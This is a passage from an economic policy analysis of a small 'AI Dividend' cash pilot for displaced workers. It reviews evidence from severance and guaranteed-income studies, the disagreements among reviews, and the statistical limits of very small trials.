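Cash also seems to help people look for work farther away. Bekhtiar and Winter-Ebmer studied about 534,000 job losses using the same Austrian cutoff, and measured the driving distance from the old employer to the new one. Severance pay raised mobility by 8 to 12 percent. Low-wage workers, low-skilled workers and women, who usually move less, accounted for most of the increase.

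In theory, the money could instead have made it easier to stay in a town with few jobs. IHS's *Cash-on-Hand and Labor Mobility*, a summary from the institute where Bekhtiar works, points to deposits on new apartments, moving trucks and the first weeks of commuting as costs that people without savings cannot afford. The Austrian evidence is stronger support for the idea that cash removes obstacles to work than anything in the OpenResearch trial, where recipients moved only slightly more often. However, a job farther away is not necessarily better.

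Changing occupation may depend on cash for a similar reason. People who switch fields often earn less at first, and Soenarjo finds that displaced workers with more savings are more likely to switch. For someone in a shrinking field, being able to switch could matter more than a slightly higher wage there.

### One payment or twelve

The AI Dividend pays monthly, while Austrian workers received their severance all at once. Brazilian workers who lose formal jobs also receive large lump sums. Gerard and Naritomi's *Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing* used shop receipts to track the spending of workers whose lump sums averaged 4.7 months' wages. Their spending rose by 35 percent when they lost their jobs, including on everyday goods such as food, and later settled 14 percent below its level before the job loss. Workers fired for misconduct, who get no payments,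 cut their spending immediately.

Gerard and Naritomi then simulated what would happen if workers received the same total in five monthly installments, whether or not they found a job. In their model, workers spend most of a lump sum within two months, while installments keep their spending steady for all five. No government had tried the installment plan, so this is a prediction. But most benefit applicants they surveyed in São Paulo said they would not want all their unemployment insurance at once, often because they feared spending it too fast.

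Installments also have a drawback. The money lasts longer, so it reduces the pressure to find work for longer, and the model predicts a larger drop in job finding than with a lump sum. I think the monthly schedule is still better for someone whose main problem is paying the rent.

The Brazilian spending data also weaken Chetty's defense of longer searches. If people put too much weight on the present, they may put off applying for jobs and later regret it, so a longer search does not prove that they are better off.

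### Austria then and the United States now

The Austrian workers received the money as soon as they lost a job they had held for about three years. Some AI Dividend recipients had already been looking for work for more than a year when their payments began. Chetty finds that the effect of severance pay fades as a search goes on, probably because people spend the money. The effect of payments that start late and continue for months could follow a different pattern.

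The workers' jobs were different too. In Bekhtiar and Winter-Ebmer's main sample, 59 percent had blue-collar jobs and the average age was about 32. The payments are closer in size. A full year of the AI Dividend comes to $12,000, which is two months' pay for someone earning $72,000 a year and more for anyone earning less.

American workers probably need the cash more. Both countries limit ordinary unemployment insurance to roughly half a year, but Austrians whose benefits run out can apply for a lower, means-tested payment that has no general equivalent in the United States. Americans also often lose their health insurance along with their jobs, while Austria's public system continues to cover the unemployed. Both differences suggest a stronger liquidity effect among Americans with no savings. A laid-off engineer with a large severance package and a year's expenses in the bank might hardly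 respond to the extra cash.

The Swedish study suggests that lump sums slow job finding more when jobs are plentiful. In Austria, they increased mobility more in regions with high unemployment. If both patterns hold in the United States, cash would delay the return to work less in a weak job market than in a strong one, and would help more people reach jobs elsewhere, provided other places are hiring.

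## What the American pilots show together, and why reviews disagree

Most of the recent American pilots were much smaller than the Compton and OpenResearch trials, so several researchers have tried to learn more by studying many pilots together. Two reviews from 2026 seem to disagree about employment. Corinth and Mayhew's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) found that employment rose slightly in the average randomized trial but fell by about three percentage points in the four largest. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a five-page memo, concludes that cash strengthens employment.

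Neither review comes from a neutral party. Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, whose fellows have often criticized unconditional cash. The Economic Security Project campaigns for guaranteed income and helped pay for some of the early pilots.

Sources disagree even on the number of pilots. Corinth and Mayhew kept 122 of the 181 programs on the Stanford Basic Income Lab's list, dropping the experiments of the 1970s and permanent payments such as Alaska's dividend. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026), which argues that cash helps most at turning points in people's lives, counts more than 250. Of Corinth and Mayhew's 122 pilots, 52 have published results for individuals, 35 of those were randomized trials, and 30 of the trials reported whether people were working.

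Two other reviews include different sets of studies. Landry covers only four trials (Compton, Chelsea, OpenResearch and Baby's First Years) because few others met his standards for size and survey response. *Effects of Recent Guaranteed Income Pilots in the United States* (Peng, Hahm and colleagues, 2025) covers 26 studies, but nine of these are about tax credits, stimulus checks or emergency rent aid.

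| Review | Evidence | Measure of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corinth and Mayhew | 30 randomized trials | Any paid work | +0.8 points on average, −3.2 in the four largest |
| Landry | Four randomized trials | Any paid work, weekly hours | About one person in 100 stops working; half an hour less a week |
| Peng and colleagues | 26 studies, with and without random assignment | Varies by study | Mixed |
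| Economic Security Project | More than 40 pilots, with and without control groups | Mostly full-time work | Cash strengthens employment |

### What counts as evidence, and what counts as work

The Economic Security Project's memo combines randomized trials with before-and-after comparisons and recipients' own accounts. Two of its three leading examples are before-and-after figures. Employment among recipients rose from 37 to 66 percent during a pilot in Seattle, and from 49 to 63 percent in Saint Paul between the start of a pilot and six months after it ended. The memo gives no control-group figures for either city. In Compton, the share of people working rose by 16 points in the control group, which received nothing, so the 14-point rise in Saint Paul is weak evidence of what the payments did.

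Some of the other evidence is self-reported. In Arlington, Virginia, 85 percent of participants said the cash had allowed them to pursue certifications and better jobs.

The memo's better evidence is a chart of nine pilots that compares recipients' full-time work with a control group's. Economic Security Project does not explain why it chose those nine. The group also reports that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60 percent of the programs with relevant findings, so in over 40 percent it did not. In the memo's recommendations, the group drops this qualification and states that participants increased full-time employment "across more than 40 pilots."

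Full-time employment can also rise while total employment falls, for example if one recipient goes from part-time to full-time and another quits a part-time job. In Ithaca, New York, the Economic Security Project reports a 10-point rise in full-time work among recipients, while Corinth and Mayhew report no effect on the share with any job. For the Los Angeles pilot, the largest with 3,202 recipients, Peng and colleagues report a gain in full-time employment and Corinth and Mayhew report a four-point fall in employment, which could both be accurate.

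The memo's choice of which results to mention is harder to defend. It cites Tacoma for steadier incomes and Louisville for training, but omits the estimated falls in employment that Corinth and Mayhew list for those cities, eight points in Tacoma and three in Louisville. Chance could easily explain both falls, but it could also explain many of the gains in the memo. The memo reports that single parents in the OpenResearch trial were less likely to hold two jobs, but leaves out the fall in employment.

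Corinth and Mayhew include every randomized trial with an employment result, favorable or not, so their review is the better guide to the average effect. But it has weaknesses. Where a trial published no estimate of the effect, they calculated one from the employment rates, and they could not remove unpaid household work from Baltimore's figures. They also warn that the trials differ too much to combine credibly into a single estimate.

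### How an average can change sign

The plain average of 30 trials gives a pilot with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,000, which can affect the result.

| Made-up trial | Recipients | Effect on employment | Change in the number working |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | +5 points | +5 |
| B | 100 | +4 points | +4 |
| C | 100 | +3 points | +3 |
| D | 1,700 | −4 points | −68 |

A plain average of the four trials' effects gives a two-point rise in the share of people working. Weighting the trials by size gives a fall of 2.8 points, or 56 fewer people working out of 2,000 recipients. The same results can therefore suggest that cash helps people into work or keeps them out, depending on the average.

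Similarly, the real trials average +0.8 points when weighted equally, but about −0.4 when weighted by number of recipients. Both figures are close to zero and depend heavily on two cities.

| Trials included | Plain average | Weighted by recipients |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Without Denver | +0.1 | −1.2 |
| Without Los Angeles | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Without either | +0.3 | 0.0 |

*In percentage points, calculated from the effects and group sizes that Corinth and Mayhew list.*

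Denver reported the largest gain of any trial, 20 points, and accounts for most of the unweighted average. Los Angeles has 30 percent of all recipients, so it dominates the weighted average. Neither average is very useful if it depends on these two trials, because Los Angeles lost 55 percent of its sample and Denver lost nearly half.

Landry's four trials include neither city, and he gives more weight to the more precise estimates. This is better than weighting by the number of recipients, because a large trial that loses half its participants is less precise than its size suggests. But he wrote in December 2024, before the OpenResearch team doubled its estimate of the fall in employment, so the same calculation would probably show a larger fall today.

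### Why small and large trials might differ

The average effect on employment was a rise of 1.4 points in the 26 smaller trials and a fall of 3.2 points in the four largest. A small sample should not make cash better for employment, so the gap needs an explanation.

Chance accounts for much of the variation among the small trials. A typical trial in the review had about 150 recipients and 175 controls and lost over a third of them. Even if the cash did nothing, a trial like that could easily show an effect of 10 percentage points in either direction. Gainesville, Florida, and Durham, North Carolina, each paid roughly $600 a month for a year to about 110 people who had been in prison. Employment rose by six points in Gainesville and fell by three in Durham, but chance alone could explain the difference.

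Averaging 26 trials removes much, but not all, of this noise. A rough calculation puts the 95 percent interval for the gap between the small and large trials at about half a point to nine points. Without Denver, the interval reaches zero. So chance may explain the whole gap, though that is somewhat unlikely.

Attrition could also have raised the small trials' results, if recipients who found jobs were more willing to answer surveys than those who did not. The average trial lost 37 percent of its participants, while OpenResearch lost almost nobody and found a fall in employment. But Los Angeles and Compton lost at least half their samples and also found that employment fell, so high attrition does not always lead to favorable results.

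Organizers may also publish good results and withhold bad ones. Seventy of the 122 pilots have no published report, although some were still running at the time of the review. Peng and colleagues warn of publication bias because advocates are involved in much of this research, and only five of the 26 studies they reviewed had been peer reviewed. However, the published employment results do not look heavily filtered. Employment rose in 12 of the 26 smaller trials, fell in 12 and did not change in two. Montgomery County, Maryland, published its result even though employment fell by 19 points.

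The pilots may also have had truly different effects. Los Angeles and OpenResearch paid $1,000 a month, compared with an average of about $600 across the 30 trials. Corinth and Mayhew find no sign that payments that were larger relative to income reduced work more, but they find slightly worse employment results in trials whose participants had higher incomes. OpenResearch's participants were better off than most. Many small pilots chose groups such as young parents or former prisoners, for whom a little money might remove an obstacle to work.

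Outside research fits the large trials better. Economists measure the response to extra income as an elasticity, the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in income. In the four largest trials it averages −0.18, so a 10 percent rise in income goes with a 1.8 percent fall in employment. A review for the Congressional Budget Office put the usual range at −0.1 to zero, and a study of the 2021 child tax credit found −0.34 for parents of young children.

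The reviews therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. The 95 percent interval around the plain average of +0.8 runs from roughly −2 to +4 points. A true fall of one or two points would be compatible with that average, with Landry's figure and, barely, with the four largest trials, but it would be hard to reconcile with the claim that cash generally strengthens employment.

### Stockton's job result

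A weak result about jobs from a pilot in Stockton, California, became a political argument. The Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration (SEED) began in February 2019 under Mayor Michael Tubbs and paid 125 residents $500 a month for two years. Recipients had to live in a neighborhood with a median income no higher than the city's, but their own incomes could be higher. Twenty-five of them spoke publicly about the program as a "storytelling" group, which the researchers kept separate from the main sample.

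| Share working full-time | February 2019 | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 28% | 40% | +12 points |
| Control group | 32% | 37% | +5 points |

In SEED, full-time employment rose seven percentage points more among recipients than in the control group, but because recipients had started behind, they finished only three points ahead. West, Castro Baker and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Preliminary Analysis* that the cash had "enabled recipients to find full-time employment," but they had not tested whether chance could explain the difference. Only about 90 people in each group answered the health questions after a year, and in groups that small, a seven-point difference in employment could easily be due to chance.

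The press and politicians were even less careful. The Hill's 2021 headline, *Basic income payments increased full-time employment in California study*, presented the result as an effect of the payments. According to the Pacific Research Institute, Tubbs told MSNBC, "Let's scream that from the mountaintops," and said he did not want to hear again that people with a basic income would not work.

The final paper came out two years later and does not support that confidence. West and Castro (2023), in *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, found no statistically significant effect on employment in the first year, during the pandemic, or after the payments ended. The early figures covered full-time jobs, while the paper also counts part-time workers, stay-at-home parents and other caregivers as working. Its first-year comparison covers only 46 recipients and 65 controls.

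West and Castro present the lack of a significant difference as important evidence against the fear that cash makes people unproductive, but the sample is too small to settle that question either.

### Hardship, housing and mental health

The reviews agree more about outcomes other than work. Recipients can buy more of what they need, and their finances usually improve a little. In all of Landry's four trials except Compton, recipients spent about $150 to $300 a month more than the control group. Very little of the money went on alcohol, drugs or gambling. OpenResearch's recipients spent $13 a month more on these and tobacco combined. Peng and colleagues also find mostly favorable effects on finances, though some studies report more debt or no change.

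Food security gains appeared early in the Chelsea and OpenResearch pilots and then faded. Chelsea's recipients were more food secure after one and three months, but the difference had disappeared near the end of the nine-month program. They still ate more fresh vegetables, meat and fish, however, and were more satisfied with their food.

Landry counts three of his four trials as showing better housing, but the trials measured different things. Compton's recipients felt safer from eviction. Chelsea's moved less often than the control group, OpenResearch's moved more often, and the researchers interpreted both as benefits. Chelsea paid people during the worst of the pandemic, when they may have needed to stay put, and OpenResearch found that its recipients had become more interested in moving. Both explanations are reasonable, but as in Long Beach, either more or less moving can count as a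 benefit.

Peng and colleagues find that most studies report either a temporary improvement in mental health or none. In Stockton, recipients had clearly less psychological distress than controls after one year, but the difference was no longer significant after two, even though the payments had continued. The share of recipients who could cover a $400 emergency without going into debt rose from 25 to 52 percent in the first year, while the control group's share barely changed. That advantage had also disappeared by the end of the second year.

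West and Castro suggest that the pandemic overwhelmed the benefits of $500 a month. This is plausible for Stockton, where the first year ended just before the pandemic. But OpenResearch's payments began during the pandemic, and the gains faded as conditions returned to normal. A simpler explanation for both patterns is that people got used to the money, though neither trial can prove it.

Surveys may miss some benefits. Hospital records showed 27 percent fewer emergency room visits among Chelsea's recipients, and the drop was concentrated among people who had not answered the surveys. OpenResearch found more emergency visits and Baby's First Years found no change, but both relied on participants' own reports. A reporter followed people who received about $1,300 a month in Google-supported Bay Area pilots. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), the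 reporter describes smaller benefits that economic data would not show, such as taking children to a birthday party at an amusement park for the first time.

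## How workers displaced by AI differ from earlier recipients

Most American pilots chose people because they were poor or had experienced a particular hardship, such as prison, while the AI Dividend chooses people based on how they lost work. Recipients could include a laid-off engineer whose employer blamed AI, a customer service agent whose employer gave no reason, a copywriter who lost clients, or a graduate nobody has hired. Earlier results apply better to some of these people than to others.

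### Who counts as displaced by AI

The narrowest definition of a worker displaced by AI is someone whose employer named AI as the reason for the layoff. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that 7.4 million people, including those with less than three years in the job, lost work through displacement of any kind between 2023 and 2025. That is more than 200,000 a month, so employers blame AI for roughly one displacement in 40.

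The true number could be higher, because Goldman's count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also be lower, because companies may blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons. The airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts as part of an AI overhaul while moving some corporate work overseas. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that a union accused the company of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs." *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a study in which more than 90 percent of executives said AI had had no impact on employment.

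Monthly figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced layoffs, are another reason for caution because they vary so much. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports a total of 142,393 through November, which implies about 21,000 in November alone. A few large announcements, and the reasons companies chose to give, probably explain most of the swings, since AI's ability to replace people did not fall sharply over the summer and then recover.

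Records of layoffs caused by AI may improve. California now requires employers to disclose in their mass-layoff notices when AI or other automation caused the cuts, as the law firm Littler explains in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. A program like the AI Dividend could ask applicants for such a notice, but people who lost their jobs in small layoffs would not have one.

Freelancers would not have one either. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* (2025) adds that many people in the tech industry work full-time as contractors, without the health or retirement benefits that employees get. A copywriter who has lost half of her clients still has some work, so she may be more like the part-time workers in earlier pilots than like someone who has just lost a full-time job.

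Economists can avoid relying on employers' explanations by looking at occupations whose tasks AI can do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) do this with American payroll records in *No Widespread Displacement*. They find no economy-wide job displacement. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in less exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers seems to be mainly because employers hire fewer of them, rather than lay more of them off.

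Other researchers have found similar declines in the United States and Britain, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. It is less clear how much of the gap is due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that the trends had begun to diverge before people widely used generative AI.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, nobody could say which graduates it had affected. If employers would have filled 100 entry-level jobs without AI and now fill 81, then 19 people have missed out, but a rejected applicant can't know whether they are one of them. The AI Dividend has to make this judgment about every graduate who applies.

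The effect of cash on displaced workers probably depends less on why they lost their jobs than on their bills, savings and chances of finding work. Two people with the same rent and no job offers have about the same use for $1,000, whether they lost their jobs to AI or a recession. The cause matters mainly because it helps predict whether similar jobs will come back.

### Income, work and family at the start

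| | Income before the payments | Work at the start | Family | Size of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compton | About $28,700 a year per household | About 60% working | More than four people in the average household | 19% of household income |
| OpenResearch | About $29,900 a year per household | 58% working | 57% had children at home | 40% of household income |
| Finland | Basic unemployment benefit of €697 a month | All on unemployment benefits | Benefit included a supplement for children | Mostly replaced the old benefit |
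| Austria | Wages from a job held for about three years | All had just lost a job | No family requirement | Two months' pay, or 17% of a year's |
| AI Dividend | Often low, with no published limit | Many out of work, some with reduced pay | Not published | 12% of a lost $100,000 salary, 40% of a lost $30,000 one |

*The AI Dividend row assumes $1,000 a month for a full year.*

Someone who has lost a $100,000 salary will probably still need a job soon, because $1,000 a month covers little of a mortgage and a family's health insurance. The payments should therefore delay that person's return to work less than they would a typical OpenResearch participant's, but they would also prevent less hardship. College graduates in the OpenResearch study hardly changed how much they worked, which fits this prediction, although the estimate for them is imprecise.

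The 12 percent figure can mislead because it compares the payment with income that has stopped. A single person with no other income may live almost entirely on the $1,000. The payment would cover a fifth of the expenses of a recipient who needs $5,000 a month, but two thirds for someone who shares an apartment and needs $1,500.

Many of the AI Dividend's first recipients had low incomes and some faced homelessness, so they are probably closer to the second case. Earlier pilots may be a reasonable guide to how much difference the money makes to them. Those pilots are a worse guide to the former Oracle employees, whom the program has helped organize but has not paid.

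Recipients' families are harder to compare. In the OpenResearch trial, about half of the reduction in a couple's working hours came from the recipient's partner. If most AI Dividend recipients are young and single, few will have a partner who might work less or whose wages they could rely on.

### What $1,000 adds to other benefits

For someone on the maximum unemployment benefit, the AI Dividend would be a modest addition in Massachusetts but would nearly double their income in Mississippi. After the benefits run out, the dividend might be their only income.

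Unemployment benefits traditionally last 26 weeks, but Arkansas, Florida and North Carolina have cut this to 12, according to *AI layoffs are coming* (Munis, 2026). In many states, benefits replace about 30 percent of a worker's old wage or less. By August 2026, 1.9 million people, or 27 percent of the unemployed, had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

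The payment's effect can therefore depend on when it starts. A Florida worker who received it from the day of a layoff would have both the payment and unemployment benefits for up to 12 weeks, then only the payment. Someone who had been looking for work for a year would go from no benefits to $1,000 a month, without the job-search rules that come with unemployment insurance. Some early AI Dividend recipients had been looking for at least a year.

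Munis reports that nearly three quarters of unemployed people did not apply for unemployment benefits in 2022, most often because they thought they were ineligible, and that only about 55 percent of applicants receive them. These figures suggest that about one unemployed person in seven gets benefits.

For people who qualify for unemployment insurance, help with applying could be worth more than the AI Dividend. Twenty-six weeks of benefits at the Massachusetts maximum comes to about $28,700, compared with $12,000 for a full year of AI Dividend payments. Munis notes that people who belonged to a union in their last job are twice as likely to apply, partly because unions help them through the process. What We Will plans to offer laid-off workers similar help.

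Means-tested benefits, such as food aid, create a different problem because they shrink as income rises. If a recipient lost 30 cents of other help for each dollar of the stipend, the $1,000 would be worth only $700. The Compton and OpenResearch organizers took steps to prevent such losses, but the AI Dividend's organizers do not appear to have announced any. Low-income recipients, whom the cash would otherwise help most, have the most to lose.

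### Lower pay in the next job

Many displaced workers earn less even after they find new work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics looked at people who had lost a full-time job they had held for at least three years and were back in full-time work by January 2026. About 49 percent of them earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier.

Losing a job to technology can hurt workers for years. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Goldman research on individual workers going back to 1979. People who lost jobs to technology had slower real earnings growth than other displaced workers and remained more likely to become unemployed again. Over 10 years, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others displaced by technology. People who had spent less time in the lost job also did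 better, probably because their skills were easier to use elsewhere.

Goldman sees early signs of the same pattern with AI. Workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The one-year figure may come from a small group, because Goldman used a January 2026 survey, and people displaced in 2025 had lost their jobs at most a year before it. AI-exposed industries may also have been hiring less for reasons other than AI.

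Suppose an engineer loses a $100,000 job, spends six months out of work and then finds a job that pays $85,000. The engineer loses $50,000 in pay while unemployed and another $15,000 a year in the new job, so after four years the lower salary has cost more than the unemployment did. A full year of the AI Dividend would replace $12,000 of these losses.

For someone who has lost a high salary, a better job can be worth a longer search. Waiting one more month for a job that pays 5 percent more than $85,000 would cost about $7,000, and the higher salary would make up for it in less than two years. Neither OpenResearch nor the Austrian severance study found that cash led to clearly better jobs, but most of their participants did not have a high salary to recover. The Austrian workers had also held their jobs for only about three years. Someone with 15 years at Oracle has more to lose by accepting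 the first offer, although waiting will not help if employers no longer want that experience.

### Does cash help most during transitions?

The Economic Security Project argues that cash has its largest and most consistent effects when people's lives are changing, such as after a birth, a release from prison or a layoff. If that is right, the AI Dividend could do more good per dollar than pilots that paid people regardless of whether they were going through such a change.

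The idea that cash helps most during a transition makes sense for hardship, and the liquidity effect of severance pay supports it. But to show this, researchers would need to give the same payments to people who are in a transition and people who are not, and compare the effects. Economic Security Project mostly cites separate programs that served different groups and measured different outcomes.

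Its section on work offers four examples, none of which selected people because they had just lost a job:

- Baltimore paid young parents $1,000 a month for two years. They were more than twice as likely as the control group to apply for college or job training. This comes from a randomized trial, but with only 130 recipients and 158 controls.
- Tacoma paid working families, who were more likely than controls to have full-time jobs at nearly every check. As Corinth and Mayhew's figures show, however, the estimated effect on having any job was negative.
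- Seattle paid people who faced serious barriers to employment, and the evidence is the before-and-after rise in their employment.
- Santa Fe paid parents at a community college. Full-time employment rose by 19 percentage points, but the main text gives no figure for a control group.

An example from outside the job market shows why control groups matter. In New York City, homelessness among young people who had left foster care fell from 13 to 1 percent during a year of payments. But a separate evaluation using city records, cited in an endnote, found that recipients and a control group used shelters at similarly low rates. The two evaluations measured different things, but the second gives little reason to think the cash caused the whole improvement.

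The evidence on people leaving prison is stronger. In two California counties, parole violations in the first six months were 41 percent lower among people offered up to $2,750 than in a comparison group, although the money was not randomly assigned.

Economic Security Project also calls severance pay a form of transitional cash, and Austria's severance rule is a much better test of cash after a layoff than any of the four pilots. In Austria, severance pay slowed job finding and did little for the quality of the next job. So cash may well be especially valuable after a layoff because it lets people pay their bills while they look for work, even if it doesn't get them back to work sooner.

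The group responds to disappointing results by arguing that short-term payments should not have to produce lasting gains in earnings or savings. That is fair, but by the same reasoning the AI Dividend would not have to meet its own goal of getting people into new jobs. Two newer programs should provide better evidence on whether payments can help with that goal. Los Angeles has paid $1,000 a month to community college students training for healthcare careers, and New Mexico is testing the same amount for adults in job training.

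### Temporary job loss and lasting job scarcity

In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025), one of the economists who studied Alaska's dividend, argues that the right kind of help depends on how AI affects the number of jobs. Marinescu describes two extremes. If AI raises unemployment only briefly, governments should insure workers against lost income and help them move into new jobs and industries. If it causes large-scale, persistent joblessness, governments should guarantee people an income and put less emphasis on getting them into work.

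The usual worry that unconditional cash discourages work matters less when jobs are scarce. A person who stops looking may leave a job unfilled when employers have plenty of vacancies, but if there are only 80 jobs for every 100 people who want one, someone else will probably take it and total employment will hardly change.

Because nobody knows which future is coming, Marinescu proposes a program for each. AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job. The Digital Dividend would give everyone a small cash payment, funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could increase the payment if jobs became scarce.

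Despite its name, the AI Dividend is closer to Marinescu's insurance program than to a dividend, because it is temporary and meant to lead to a new job. But it has no wage insurance, so it does little for workers whose new job pays less. Like the AI Dividend, Marinescu's program would have to decide whose job loss AI caused, but on a far larger scale.

Today's labor market is much closer to the first case. The unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in August 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, which is weak but far from a collapse. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects another year of a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which few people lose their jobs but those without one struggle to get hired. Goldman also estimates that AI could displace one worker in 11, and that most of the layoffs would probably not come until a recession, according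 to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

A one-year pilot now is therefore relevant mainly to temporary job loss. Even apart from the small number of recipients, it can't show how people would live on a lasting guarantee, or how wages would change if millions received one. Graduates trying to enter software may already face something like a lasting shortage of jobs in their field. But they can still try healthcare or the skilled trades, as Cort suggests for some recipients. They might not have that option if jobs were scarce everywhere.

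## What a pilot of 25 to 50 people can measure

The AI Dividend has too few recipients to show whether its payments help people find work, unless the effect is very large. Many other pilots have the same problem. Of the 122 American programs that Corinth and Mayhew reviewed, 18 had fewer than 50 recipients. None of those 18 is among the 30 randomized trials with employment results, and the smallest treatment group in those trials had 100 people. Researchers can still learn useful things from a program this small, mostly about how to run one well.

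### The smallest effect a trial can find

Suppose the organizers had held a lottery and followed 50 recipients and 50 controls. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that such a trial would usually find. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, recommends it as a simple measure of a study's power because it comes in the same units as the result, such as dollars or percentage points. For the share of people working, the formula is:

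minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p is the share who would be working without the payments, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recipients and controls. If half of the controls find jobs, p is 0.5, and with 50 people in each group the square root is √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. This is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce between the two groups. Even if the payments had no effect on employment, a gap of 10 points in either direction would be unremarkable.

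Multiplying by 2.8 gives 28 points. The trial would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the payments raised the share of people working from 50 percent to at least 78 percent, or lowered it to 22 percent or less.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. If the payments have no effect, the estimate will land more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in only 5 percent of trials, so researchers usually call an estimate beyond that point significant. But if the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of trials would produce a smaller estimate and miss it. The true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80 percent of trials to detect it, which is a statistical power of 80 percent.

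Bloom would use a smaller multiplier of about 2.5, which would lower the 28 points to 25. This multiplier comes from testing only whether a program has the effect its organizers intend. Such a test suits a program that is unlikely to do harm, but several earlier trials found that cash reduced employment, so a trial of the AI Dividend should test for effects in both directions.

The value of p has fairly little effect on the detectable effect. Bloom (2006) notes in *The Core Analytics of Randomized Experiments for Social Research* that researchers usually assume 0.5 to be cautious, because p(1 − p) is largest there. If 66 percent of controls found work, as in the government's survey of displaced workers, the detectable effect would still be about 27 points.

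| Recipients | Controls | Smallest detectable effect on employment | Payments at $12,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 40 points | $300,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 28 points | $600,000 |
| 250 | 250 | 12.5 points | $3 million |
| 2,450 | 2,450 | 4 points | $29.4 million |

OpenResearch found a fall in employment of roughly four percentage points. Detecting an effect of that size would cost almost 100 times the AI Dividend's starting money, because halving the detectable effect requires quadrupling the sample.

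A statistically significant result from a small trial can also be misleading. If the payments lowered employment by four percentage points, a trial with 50 people in each group would have about a 7 percent chance of producing a significant result. The measured difference would have to be at least 20 points, five times the true effect. Roughly one in eight significant results would show an increase in employment instead of a decrease.

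Other outcomes are no easier to measure. According to the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs*, the standard deviation of earnings, a measure of how much they vary between people, is often about as large as the average. With 50 people in each group, the payments would then have to change average earnings by about 56 percent for the pilot to detect an effect. For an index of stress or housing security, the smallest detectable effect would be 0.56 standard deviations. The clearest benefit in Compton, greater housing security, was about half that size.

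### When half the answers are missing

About half the households in Compton missed the main survey, and response rates in Long Beach were similar. If that happened in a trial with 50 people in each group, 25 would remain in each, and the smallest effect the trial could detect would rise from 28 to 40 points.

Even this assumes that the people who drop out are similar to those who stay. Suppose 15 of the 25 recipients who reply are working, compared with 10 of the 25 controls. The payments appear to raise employment by 20 percentage points. If all the missing recipients are out of work and all the missing controls have jobs, employment is actually 40 points lower among recipients. In the opposite case, it is 60 points higher. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone can't rule them out.

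In their analysis plan for the Compton study, *Household Response to a Guaranteed Income Policy*, Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues (2023) promised to check whether recipients dropped out more often than controls and whether different kinds of people dropped out of each group. If the losses looked worrying, they would calculate a range of possible effects like the one above. Such a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, but for a very small trial it may be too wide to be useful.

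Recipients who never collect the money also weaken a trial, since the offer changes nothing for them. In an example from J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a trial needs four times as many people because only half the treatment group takes up the program. If a tenth of the AI Dividend's recipients never collected, as in Compton, the 28 points would become 31.

### What remains without a control group

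The AI Dividend does not appear to have a control group. If 30 of 50 recipients find work, the share is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 46 to 74 percent. That is a fair estimate of how many people in the same position would find work with the program, but not of how many would find work without it. The payments helped if 50 percent would have found work without them, but did harm if 70 percent would have.

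Adding recipients would not solve this problem. If 3,000 of 5,000 recipients found jobs, the interval would shrink to between 59 and 61 percent, but the effect of the payments would be just as uncertain.

Salazar told Business Insider that without the support, participants "could fall into permanent unemployment." He may be right about some of them, especially those facing homelessness. But his claim is about what would happen without the money, and the program is not following anyone who didn't get it.

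### Limits that more recipients would not remove

#### Rolling selection by staff

Because staff choose the recipients, rejected applicants are a poor comparison group. Selecting people over several months also makes it hard to explain any difference in outcomes between earlier and later recipients. Applicants who find jobs quickly may withdraw before anyone contacts them, leaving more people who are struggling among the later recipients. Later recipients also face a different job market and receive more developed mentoring.

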